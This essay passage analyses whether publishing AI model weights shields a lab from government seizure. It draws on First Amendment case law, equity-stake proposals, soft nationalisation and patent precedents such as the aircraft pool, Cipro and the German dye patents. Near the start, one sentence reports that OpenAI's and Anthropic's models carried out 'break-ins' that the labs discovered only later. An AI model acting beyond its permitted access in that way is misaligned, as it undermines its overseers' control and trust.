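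A government may know that a release is coming without knowing that the model is dangerous. In the bioweapon scenario, only the lab's own tests reveal what the model can do. Officials know that AI in general might help someone make such a weapon, but they would have to learn about this model from the lab's staff. The lab's executives know what it can do but wrongly trust the safeguards. Real developers have been surprised too. Just Security reports that OpenAI and Anthropic learned of their models' break-ins only days or weeks afterwards.

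Governments can also be slow. Aschenbrenner writes that Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, and that the resulting committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 after months of waiting. The full project began in December 1941. A lab that publishes each model as soon as it exists leaves far less time, so a slow government would act too late to stop the release. A government that knows it is slow might act years early, against the lab's policy of publishing rather than a particular model.

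### Whether the state could lawfully stop a release

The first obstacle in the United States is that officials need legal authority. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license model releases, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize major agency decisions. Mark and Scher also fear that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

The second obstacle is the First Amendment. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it occurs, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test associated with the case requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. A federal judge found that test met in 1979,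 when a magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to face this test and probably to fail it without hard evidence of harm. A licensing system would be easier to defend in court. Courts can accept licensing even for speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify each refusal. The present American system would do badly on clear standards because its framework is unpublished.

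All of this applies only if publishing weights is speech. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that courts have not settled that question. Many people in the software industry believe they did in the 1990s, when the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein won the right to publish his encryption program. But the appeals court ruled only on source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read, and it later withdrew its opinion. Weights are billions of numbers that tell a computer what to do, and even a skilled engineer can't read them.

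Rozenshtein borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because then almost everything would be speech. Mark and Scher reach a similar view for different reasons. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights that training produces.

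Lawyers on the other side usually base their argument on a model's output. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source and that a company exercises editorial judgment when it chooses training data and sets a model's limits. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, also draws on recent Supreme Court guidance about editorial judgment. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

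These arguments are stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, but most people use models through a company's website and don't need the weights. The concession matters more for someone who wants to run an open model privately. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi reports that after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Dean Ball called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression. Ball wanted better arguments than the slogan "code is speech".

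The government might win even if weights are speech. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, a federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covered the code but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. But that case concerned help given directly to particular groups, whereas a lab that publishes a model makes it available to everyone.

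If Rozenshtein is right, a radically open lab has the least legal protection for publishing weights, which is what its government would most want to stop. The lab might lose that right, though it could probably go on publishing papers. Because the legal question remains open, Vagle recommends building First Amendment safeguards into any licensing system from the start.

A government may also get what it wants without winning in court. In 1971 judges kept the New York Times from printing more of the Pentagon Papers for about two weeks while the case went on. That is longer than the gap between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights. In June 2026 officials got OpenAI to hold back its model just by asking.

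### When another lab publishes anyway

The most common argument against stopping a release is that someone abroad will publish something just as good. In that case, the government takes on the burden of intervening and its rivals get the technology anyway. Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks, made this possibility a practical concern for Washington.

In the simple model, *q* is the chance that rivals get the technology even after the state acts. It was 0.1 with no comparable foreign publisher. If there is one, *q* might be 0.9, and the state that wants to deny rivals the technology would lose 30 by taking over the lab instead of gaining 34. The result is different for a ban on release alone, which costs 10 instead of 60.

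| Chance that rivals get the technology anyway (*q*) | Gain from a takeover | Gain from a ban on release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 62 |
| 0.6 | −6 | 22 |
| 0.9 | −30 | −2 |

A takeover stops being worthwhile for the government once *q* passes about 0.53, but a ban on publishing remains worthwhile until *q* reaches about 0.88. It therefore takes much more foreign competition to protect a lab's freedom to publish than to protect the lab from nationalisation.

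Bostrom's argument about races implies that the more developers publish, the more of them stay close to the front, and the less a government achieves by stopping any one of them. An open lab would therefore be fairly safe among many other open labs but much more exposed if all its rivals were closed, because the government could then keep the technology in few hands by stopping that lab from publishing.

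Officials can dispute the value of *q*. A model that arrives six months later is not an equal substitute if the weaknesses it would have exploited can be fixed in that time. Officials may also think that foreign labs depend on American ones. US officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Just Security quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have made much difference to Kimi K3. If foreign labs learn mainly from American work, stopping an American release would also slow them, and *q* would be lower than it looks.

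A government could also try to stop the foreign publishers. Just Security lists measures that US officials floated against Chinese models, including declaring a national emergency and banning the models from government systems. These would bind only American users, and 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An agreement with Beijing could restrict the publishers themselves, and Wasil and colleagues thought a treaty possible if each side could verify the other's actions. Such a treaty would remove the open lab's protection in both countries.

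The reply that foreign developers would publish anyway is weakest for the lab with the best model in the world, because nobody else can publish an equal. A lab that trails by a few months can tell its government that stopping it would be pointless, but the leader can't. Under a policy of radical openness, the leader would be promising to publish the one model that its government could still keep from everybody else.

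## The view that governments want what publishing does not give away

A government that downloads a frontier model gets the capabilities its developer had when training ended. The developer still has the engineers who built the model, the computers they used and their unfinished work on its successor. Some people think governments want these things more than the weights. If they are right, publishing does little to raise or lower the risk that a government takes control of the developer.

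Besides this remainder, governments may want income from a lab's future profits and some power to decide what the lab builds, who may use it and when it should stop. In the simple model, all of this counts towards R.

A radically open lab will publish its next model too, so a government that waits will get it for free. But it will get the model on the same day as everyone else, trained for whatever purposes the lab chose. A government that wants a model six months before its rivals, or one that is good at something the lab has no interest in, needs influence inside the lab during training.

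### Shares for the public

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His stated reason was money, and according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he told reporters that the American public could become "a partner" in the industry. Five days later he promised to meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss the idea.

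The idea came partly from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised it with the administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. Under the version discussed that June, OpenAI would donate the shares. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading AI company to hand over 5 percent. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026).

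In early July 2026 this was still a proposal, and Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about giving up shares. Tech Times takes Anthropic's absence from the talks as a sign that companies can refuse, but that refusing creates friction with the government that regulates them. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, thinks Trump was demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. If Masnick is right, the donation would be state appropriation, because the companies would not have agreed freely.

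Downloading published weights does not give a government a share of the developer's income. But a lab that sells access to its models will earn less once competitors can run the same models, so a stake in the lab will be worth less. Publishing therefore weakens the financial motive for taking control by making the lab poorer, which few labs would choose as a form of protection.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more than 5 percent. Under the bill text he released on June 18, 2026, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares. The tax would put half of each company into a federal fund that could never sell the shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI arms so that the tax applied only to those arms. The president would appoint a seven-member board to oversee the fund, subject to Senate confirmation.

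McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund's estimated value at $7 trillion, enough to pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year, or roughly $350 billion annually in total. Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he admits that many AI companies do not make a profit.

Sanders also wants control. The board could use its voting shares to stop decisions that might put large numbers of people out of work. Sanders says he goes further than Altman because he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". Publication would barely weaken this reason, because people with the weights could run the model but could not stop the lab from training a more disruptive one. The $200 million threshold might spare a lab that gives its models away and sells little else, but a lab with such low sales would struggle to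 pay for frontier training.

When Roll Call described the bill in June, it had no number yet and little chance of becoming law under a Republican Congress.

### Seizure without payment

The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation in a column for the news outlet Zeteo on October 30, 2026. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he reposted it three days later with a clarification. The reposted version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), says the owners should get nothing. One reader had told him how much France paid for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Doukas and Padmanabhan (2002), in *The Operational Hedging Properties of Intangible Assets*, cite an estimate that the French firms received an average premium of about 20 percent.

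Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men. He expects it to destroy white-collar jobs, as deindustrialisation destroyed factory jobs, and he objects to the industry embedding itself in the security services. He also points out that a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance at above 10 percent that AI will kill everyone within a decade.

Publishing the weights would partly answer the complaint about a few men, since nobody would need their permission to use the models, but they would still decide what to train next. It would not help people whose jobs disappear. Anyone who takes the comparison with a weapon of mass destruction literally should oppose publication, because it would give the weapon to everybody. Publication therefore weakens or strengthens Ackerman's case depending on which of his reasons matters most.

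No bill backs the proposal in Ackerman's column, and its legal basis is doubtful. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, but Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a president cannot seize private property without Congress, and that the sections of the act that would allow seizure have expired. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the same law to compel supply from Anthropic, which would have left the owners in place.

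Opponents of government ownership can make their case without mentioning openness. Adam Thierer makes a free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out ten days before Sanders's bill. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that an industry finds out which ideas work through competition, and that officials who owned part of it would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also thinks government control of information technology threatens free speech.

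These are reasons why a government shouldn't take control, whether or not a lab publishes its weights, but a government that wants control badly enough may accept slower innovation. Thierer does expose a gap in the view that governments will always want what publishing does not give away. He recommends broad taxes and general regulation instead, and Amodei has suggested that taxes on the relevant companies could pay for income support if AI displaces many workers. A government can tax a lab's profits or regulate its products without owning it, so a wish for income or influence need not lead to a takeover.

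### Control without a takeover

A government can acquire most of the influence it wants over a company without announcing a takeover. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) uses its title for a process in which the US government gains control over frontier labs by adding one policy after another. It lists thirteen sets of measures, including monitoring a lab's daily operations, restricting its customers, limiting how it deploys models, controlling what research it publishes and buying shares in it. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to something close to direct control.

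Cheng and Katzke give several reasons why a single government project is unlikely. More than $1 trillion of private money had gone into the industry by 2024, and tens of thousands of people worked in it. Several leading labs belong to companies that were each worth more than $1 trillion and have built their long-term plans around AI. They also think the government cares mainly about a few things, such as cyber operations, weapons and keeping the technology from China. It can control those without owning the developers, and ownership would add legal and political trouble.

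One reader replied that this treats AI as a normal technology. The reader argued that a government seriously worried about superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles and end up with something indistinguishable from full nationalisation. Cheng and Katzke answered that politicians take time to become that worried and would try smaller measures during the two to five years in between.

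So far events fit the essay well. By mid-2026 the government was reviewing models before release, approving one lab's customers individually and discussing ownership stakes. But the essay's thirteen broad sets of measures cover nearly everything a government could do to a company, so it would be surprising if none had appeared. Its forecast that Washington will stop short of a takeover is more informative but still untested.

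Soft nationalisation matters for the argument about openness because its low cost can make it worthwhile for a government even after publication has made a takeover pointless. In the simple model, a government that takes over a lab after publication loses more than 30, whatever its motive. If it instead accepts donated shares that bring it a quarter of the remainder of 20, at a cost of 2, it gains a net 3.

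Publishing gives a government less reason to use some of the other measures. A government that can run a published model on its own computers has less need for a contract with the developer, so the developer loses some business but is also less exposed to official pressure. Publishing does not remove the reason for rules about staff. In one of Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia offer American researchers tens of millions of dollars a year in 2027, and hundreds of them leave. The US government would be alarmed even if their employers had published everything, because the researchers would take their tacit knowledge with them. The essay's list of measures goes as far as requiring key researchers to work for the government.

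### What governments have seized before

The best-known idea about which companies governments seize is the obsolescing bargain, which the economist Raymond Vernon introduced in 1971 (Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). A foreign mining company can get good terms before it digs, because the government needs its money and skill and the company could invest elsewhere. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it. As local officials and engineers learn the business, the government needs the company less, so it raises taxes, adds conditions and may finally seize the mine.

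Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, draws on the political scientist Stephen Kobrin's counts to report 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. Kobrin counted all seizures in one industry in one country in one year as one act, so the seizure of 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka could count the same as that of a single huge copper company. Of the more than 300 governments in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts.

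Kennedy thinks politics explains this better than bargaining power does. Most of the 28 were nationalist governments that resented foreign control of banks, oil or mines, often after colonial rule. Seizures became much rarer in the 1980s. Kobrin thought the main reason was that governments had gained enough administrative and technical skill to control foreign companies through regulation, so they no longer needed to own them.

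Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics?*, found that developing countries tended to expropriate mining companies during mineral price booms, when there was more profit to take, and that democracies did so more often. He found the same timing in Australia and Canada. If AI follows this pattern, labs that lose money are fairly safe from governments that want income, but the danger will grow when labs make large profits.

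The obsolescing bargain doesn't apply equally to every industry. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Governments gained power over firms whose technology had matured, as they had over mines. Where technology kept changing, governments gained power very slowly, and the firms' position could even improve. Oil companies recovered some of their bargaining power when drilling moved into deep water and became technically difficult again.

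A frontier lab has some protection from seizure, because a government that takes it over will soon own an outdated model unless the staff keep working. Even a government that badly wants the next model may find that seizing the lab is a poor way to get it.

These studies mostly concern foreign companies in poorer countries, whereas American labs are domestic companies. That may make the labs less exposed, since a government can't present seizing them as resistance to foreign domination. But Vernon noticed late in his life that rich countries had also begun to expect more of their own multinationals. A domestic lab is also less able to leave. Redwood Research points out that a departing frontier lab would have to move millions of chips, which the president could stop with export controls, and that he could use emergency powers to block the transfer of its money and weights.

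### A data centre, a research team and a file

The history suggests asking whether the owner can move an asset out of reach and whether the state can run it without the owner.

| Asset | Can the owner move it? | Can the state run it alone? | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | No | Mostly, with hired operators and a supply of new chips | None |
| Research team | Its members can resign | No | Little |
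| Secret weights | Yes, but the state can forbid it | Yes, until the model is outdated | The state has nothing left to take |

A data centre is the closest thing in AI to a mine, because it can't be moved, it is expensive to build, and competent engineers can run it whoever owns it. But it may not belong to the lab. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the computing that frontier companies use, and almost all their AI data centres are in the United States. A government that wanted computing capacity could therefore go to the cloud companies instead of the lab. The lab would remain independent but lose the means to train another model, and publishing its old models would not prevent that.

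A research team is hard to seize because skilled people can leave or refuse to work hard. Documents do not replace them, as American companies learned when they tried to use seized German dye patents after the First World War.

There is some evidence that know-how protects a company in this way. Doukas and Padmanabhan studied 114 announcements between 1965 and 1988 that an American company was giving up foreign operations under pressure. Share prices fell by 0.6 percent on the day of the announcement, after adjusting for the market, among firms that spent less than their industry's median on research and advertising, but barely moved among the others. Firms rich in know-how could apparently replace the lost revenue elsewhere. A frontier lab would have less protection, because those companies lost one subsidiary and kept their head offices, whereas a lab seized by its own government would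 have nowhere else to earn revenue.

Secret weights are worth seizing because the owner has already paid for the training, copying the file costs almost nothing, and the model runs without the people who made it. However, they become outdated within months. Publishing the weights removes them as a target, and the developer's remaining assets are either hard to operate without consent or already held by someone else.

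Resignations limit how much a state gains by taking the remainder by force. In the simple model, a remainder of 70 made a takeover worthwhile even after publication. But if resignations lower the state's payoff by 20 more than it expected, it loses 2 if it mainly wants to use the technology and 8 if it mainly wants to deny it to others. Governments that understand this will prefer shares, contracts and reviews, because these keep the researchers in their jobs.

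### Four questions that divide the views

People who disagree about whether publishing protects a lab are usually giving different answers to one of four questions.

1. **Does the government want to use the technology or to keep it from others?** Publishing satisfies the first wish and defeats the second. A government may not have one settled answer. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of Anthropic's models, and a few months later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from them.

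2. **Does publication come before the state acts?** For a radically open lab the answer is always yes for the last model and not yet for the one in training. What happens to that one depends on how early officials notice what a model can do, and on whether the law lets them act on a forecast.

3. **How much is the remainder worth to the state?** The answer depends on what a government could keep after a takeover and on whether taxes or regulation would get it the same things more cheaply. If the remainder is worth very little, publishing can decide the matter. If it is worth a lot, officials will look for some form of control over an open lab too.

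4. **Would a rival publish something as good anyway?** If so, the denial motive fades. The use motive fades only if the government trusts the rival's model, and a government that won't use foreign models may want a firmer hold on the labs it has at home.

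## Compulsory licensing and government use of patents

To get a patent, an inventor publishes a description of the invention that a skilled person could follow. In return, the inventor can stop everyone else from making, using or selling it, now usually until twenty years after the application. Patents therefore show what governments do when they can read about a technology but lack permission to use it. If publishing removes the motive for a takeover, we would expect governments to get that permission without taking over the company.

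### Use first, pay later

In the United States, the government can give itself permission to use a patented invention under section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*.

If the Army wants a radio that contains a patented part, it doesn't have to ask the patent owner, declare an emergency or offer a price first. It can build the radio itself or hire a contractor, and a standard clause in the contract can give the government's consent to the use of any American patent. The owner can't get a court order to stop the work or sue the contractor, and can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". That usually means a royalty, and the owner has to show that the patent is valid and that the Army used the invention. The owner keeps the patent and can still enforce it against private companies.

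The law began as a protection for inventors. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) explains, courts had held that a patent owner could sue the government only if the two had an implied contract. Congress created the right to compensation in 1910. Contractors could still be sued, and in 1918 the Supreme Court allowed a patent suit against a shipyard building destroyers for the Navy. Congress responded within months by extending the rule to anyone making things "for the United States", and in 1942 it specified that this covers contractors and subcontractors who act with the government's consent.

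A dispute over Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine has tested how far that protection goes. In August 2020 the Army agreed to buy the vaccine, and it eventually paid about $8.2 billion for just over 500 million doses. Two companies with patents on the technology, Arbutus and Genevant, sued Moderna. The trial judge accepted that the Army had consented to any infringement. But the judge ruled that only the roughly six million doses given to federal employees were for the government, so the companies could sue Moderna over the other 494 million, which were for the public.

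Moderna agreed in March 2026 to pay $950 million, and up to $1.3 billion more if the appeal court upholds the ruling, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). The Justice Department sided with Moderna, arguing that anything the government buys under such a contract is for the government, and that the ruling would expose its suppliers to court orders and raise its prices. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* reports that one appeal judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine effort didn't qualify. Nobody disputes that the government may use patented inventions for its own needs, but it is uncertain whether this covers inventions it buys for the public.

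### Aeroplanes in 1917

The 1917 dispute over aeroplane patents took place while government contractors could still be sued for infringement. Bittlingmayer (1988), in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, traces it to the Wright brothers' 1906 patent on a way to keep an aeroplane level. The brothers sued a rival manufacturer, Glenn Curtiss, in 1909 and won in 1914. Curtiss then changed a detail of his controls, which forced the Wright company to sue again. When the United States was about to enter the First World War, the company's successor, Wright-Martin, was demanding $1,000 per aeroplane and threatening to sue practically every manufacturer. Some firms hesitated to accept military contracts.

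In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement. The federal National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics proposed that manufacturers pool their patents. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee offered a royalty of 1.25 percent instead of the 5 percent that Wright-Martin wanted. It could promise large orders to companies that agreed. Congress also passed legislation under which the government could have taken the patents by compulsory purchase (condemnation). Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and promptly received contracts worth millions of dollars.

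Under the agreement, each member could use the others' aeroplane patents. A manufacturer paid $200 for each aeroplane it built, of which Wright-Martin received $135, Curtiss $40 and the association that ran the pool $25. Wright-Martin and Curtiss could each receive up to $2 million, and both had received the full amount by 1933. Bittlingmayer thinks the threat of government action probably explains the modest terms. The Justice Department later accused the pool of reducing competition, and a settlement ended it in 1975.

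According to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper on the pool's association, the government got access to nearly 200 patents without negotiating over each one or fighting long cases in the claims court. The companies stayed in private hands, but Wright-Martin got less than a seventh of the price it had asked for.

Historians disagree about whether the government had to step in. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents were not blocking production and that officials invented the crisis to get cheap licences. *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), an Oxford University Press blog post summarising the argument, adds that the Wright company never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing and that Congress treated 5 percent as a fair royalty even for patents owned by wartime enemies.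 Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes one of Katznelson and Howells' main claims.

If Katznelson and Howells are right, the case is worse for developers, because it means a government will threaten to take a technology just to pay less for it. They also hypothesize that the pool depressed innovation, since patenting fell and aircraft sales grew little in the following decade. The end of wartime orders could explain much of this, though.

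### A threat that rarely has to be carried out

Officials got a similar result much faster in 2001. That autumn, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and demand soared for Cipro, an antibiotic patented by the German company Bayer. Canada acted first, overriding the patent on October 19 and ordering a million generic tablets, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2001). It reversed the decision four days later, after Bayer had provided 200,000 free tablets and promised more at $1.30 each.

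On the day Canada backed down, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, told Congress that he was prepared to seek a law allowing a generic version. "The price is the question, not the supply," he said. He did not strictly need a new law, because section 1498 already allowed the government to buy from another manufacturer, provided regulators had approved its product, and leave Bayer to sue for payment. The next day, Thompson's department announced a deal for 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from $1.77, which saved the government $82 million (HHS 2001). The government also got options on two more orders of the same size, at 85 and then 75 cents a tablet.

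KFF Health News' *Bayer Agrees to Sell Cipro to Federal Government* links the deal to Thompson's threat to override the patent. Bayer kept the patent but cut its price on that order by almost half. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Cases Reshape Drug Price Debate* reported that the threat had also emboldened negotiators from Brazil, India and several African countries, which were about to ask the World Trade Organization for broad rights to override drug patents.

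In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, but gives the agency that paid for the research "march-in rights". The agency can make the owner license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms if, for example, the owner isn't bringing it into use or isn't meeting a health need. In the more than forty years since the Act passed, no agency has used these rights. They serve third parties more than the government, which has its own right to use such inventions.

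GAO's *Intellectual Property* (February 2026), a report by Congress's auditors, confirmed that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. Agencies had received about a dozen requests, most of them to lower the price of drugs or other medical products, and had declined them all. One request concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost $178,000 a year without insurance. The health department refused it in 2023 because the drug was widely available and the procedure would take too long compared with the remaining life of the patent.

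In December 2023, a federal agency proposed guidance that would let officials consider a product's price. More than 51,000 people and organisations commented, about 91 percent of them in favour. Two years later, the agency had no date for finishing the guidance.

In August 2025, during a wider fight between the Trump administration and Harvard University, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard that his department would start the march-in process against the university's patents, according to the law firm Duane Morris. GAO's interviewees said the value of march-in rights lay in the leverage they provide. Harvard's case suggests that officials can use that leverage in disputes that are not about the inventions.

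### The German dye patents

After the First World War, American chemical firms gained the right to use thousands of German patents and then struggled to make the products.

German firms received 70 percent of the US patents on synthetic organic compounds granted between 1900 and 1910, and Germany supplied 90 percent of American indigo in 1914. In October 1917 the Trading with the Enemy Act let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. In March 1918 Congress amended the law to let a government official, the Alien Property Custodian, sell enemy property, and in November it ordered the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. Between 1919 and 1926 the Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, licensed 727 chemical patents to 326 American firms at low rates, and any number of firms could license the same patent.

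The government wanted more than the use of German patents. The Custodian said he aimed to put enemy property beyond its former owners' control, and he hoped that weakening German industry would prevent another war. He took over German-owned businesses as well as patents. The descriptions in those patents had been public for years, but that did not protect the companies from a government that regarded them as part of an enemy army.

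In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Moser and Voena used the episode to study how such licences affect invention in the country that issues them. Drug companies say compulsory licensing discourages research. Merck, for example, called Brazil's licence on one of its HIV drugs an "expropriation of intellectual property".

Moser and Voena collected 128,953 US patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 broad classes of chemicals. The patent office divides these classes into 7,248 subclasses, each covering a small group of products or processes. American firms had licensed at least one German patent in 336 of these subclasses. Moser and Voena compared the change in patenting by American inventors in those 336 with the change in all the others. Developments that affected the whole chemical industry, such as tariffs and better scientific education, should show up in both groups, so they should not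 distort the comparison.

After the war, American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed subclass than expected from the comparison with other subclasses, an increase of almost 25 percent over the average of 0.62 patents per subclass per year. Across their tests, Moser and Voena estimate an increase of about 20 percent. Each additional licence was associated with more patents, and newer German patents had larger effects than older ones.

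The firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields where American invention was about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena tested for this and found that patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the war, and that French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no similar gain in the same subclasses. The result is weakest when each patent is counted only in its main subclass. The estimated rise is then 8 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the number of licences still has a significant effect. The evidence supports a real increase, but its size is less certain than the headline figure makes it look.

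German inventors received 259 US patents in 1911, 32 in 1919, and 353 in 1930. Moser and Voena take this recovery as a sign that a single emergency seizure may do little lasting harm to foreign research, though repeated seizures might have a different effect.

### What the patents left out

The Chemical Foundation issued most of its licences between 1919 and 1922, but the resulting increase in American patenting only became statistically significant in 1927 and was largest after 1931. Moser and Voena think this was because American firms first had to learn how to make the products.

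The chemical company Du Pont had the German patents and, through a British partner, some of the know-how of a confiscated German factory, but its first batches of indigo still came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents, but it couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The American authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

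German companies had also deliberately left information out of their patents. BASF's patents on making ammonia from nitrogen in the air described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but not the catalysts, without which the process doesn't work. American firms needed almost ten years to reproduce the process. During a court case in 1923, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make a gout drug by following one of the confiscated patents and failed.

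Du Pont responded by hiring German chemists. In February 1921 the authorities in Cologne issued arrest warrants for four former Bayer chemists who had signed contracts with Du Pont, accusing them of betraying commercial secrets. A newspaper report from Cologne, *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*, adds that Dutch officials had seized a trunk of documents and drawings at the border. One of the chemists denied bringing any papers or breaking his contract.

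In a statement that another newspaper printed under the headline *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, Du Pont defended itself by saying that many of the patents were incomplete or misleading and that "only a German chemist can put them into practical use". The company had an interest in saying so, but the failures at Winthrop and in the courtroom support the claim. Du Pont also claimed that American chemists had already solved many of the problems and that it mostly needed people with manufacturing experience. LearnChemE, a teaching site for chemical engineers, credits Du Pont's eventual success in dyes partly to help from British and German experts.

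The Cologne warrants show a government trying to keep know-how at home after its companies had lost their patents in America. It could not protect the published part of the technology, so it sought warrants for the people who knew the rest.

In the simple model from the first section, a gap like this lowers *a*, the share of the value that the state can get without acting. If tacit knowledge cuts *a* from 0.9 to 0.4, a state that mainly wants to use the technology gains 8 by taking over a lab that has already published, instead of losing 32. Takeover becomes worthwhile when the published material gives the state less than half of what it wants. As Winthrop found, though, owning the plant does not close the gap if the experts have left.

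### When openness is the penalty

The US government once let AT&T stay intact on the condition that it open its patents to others. AT&T ran most of the country's telephone network through the Bell System, which included the manufacturer Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest, accusing the group of using its patents to shut out other makers of telephone equipment. The Defense Department depended on Bell's engineers for weapons work, so it wanted the group kept together.

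The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Labs, but it had to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, without royalties to almost anyone who asked, and to license future patents at reasonable rates. It also had to supply technical information to licensees for a fee, evidently because a patent alone is not enough to make a product. Bell had already recognized this when it began licensing the transistor in 1952 and taught its licensees how to make one.

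The decree gave other companies access to Bell's past inventions, but Bell kept its staff, laboratories and future inventions, and the military could buy its help by contract. This fits the view that governments care most about what publishing does not give away. Openness does not guarantee independence, however. The same decree kept AT&T out of most businesses other than telephone service and government work, and a second antitrust suit led to the break-up of the Bell System in 1984.

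### Patents, papers and weights

In the aircraft and Cipro cases, the American government wanted to use a technology or buy it cheaply, and did not need to own the company. The technology's description was already public, and the government could lawfully use the technology without the owner's permission. Threatening to do so was enough to get the owner to agree to a deal. The German companies lost their American businesses as well as their patents, but in that case the government also wanted to weaken an enemy. Together, these cases are fairly good evidence that access can replace seizure when a state only wants to use a technology, at least for companies it does not regard as hostile.

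A paper describing an AI lab's training method works much like a patent. Published weights are more like a dye factory that runs without operators, which Du Pont never had. The dye case is therefore a poor guide to using a published model, but a better guide to building its successor.

Section 1498 lets the government use a patented invention but does not make the owner hand anything over. If Anthropic held a patent on every part of Claude, the Pentagon could use all of those inventions and still not have the model, which stays on the company's servers. To get Claude on its own terms, the Pentagon would need a contract, an order compelling Anthropic to supply the model, or the weights themselves. A closed lab therefore faces cruder measures than a patent owner does, which supports the argument that publishing protects a developer from a state that wants to use its model.

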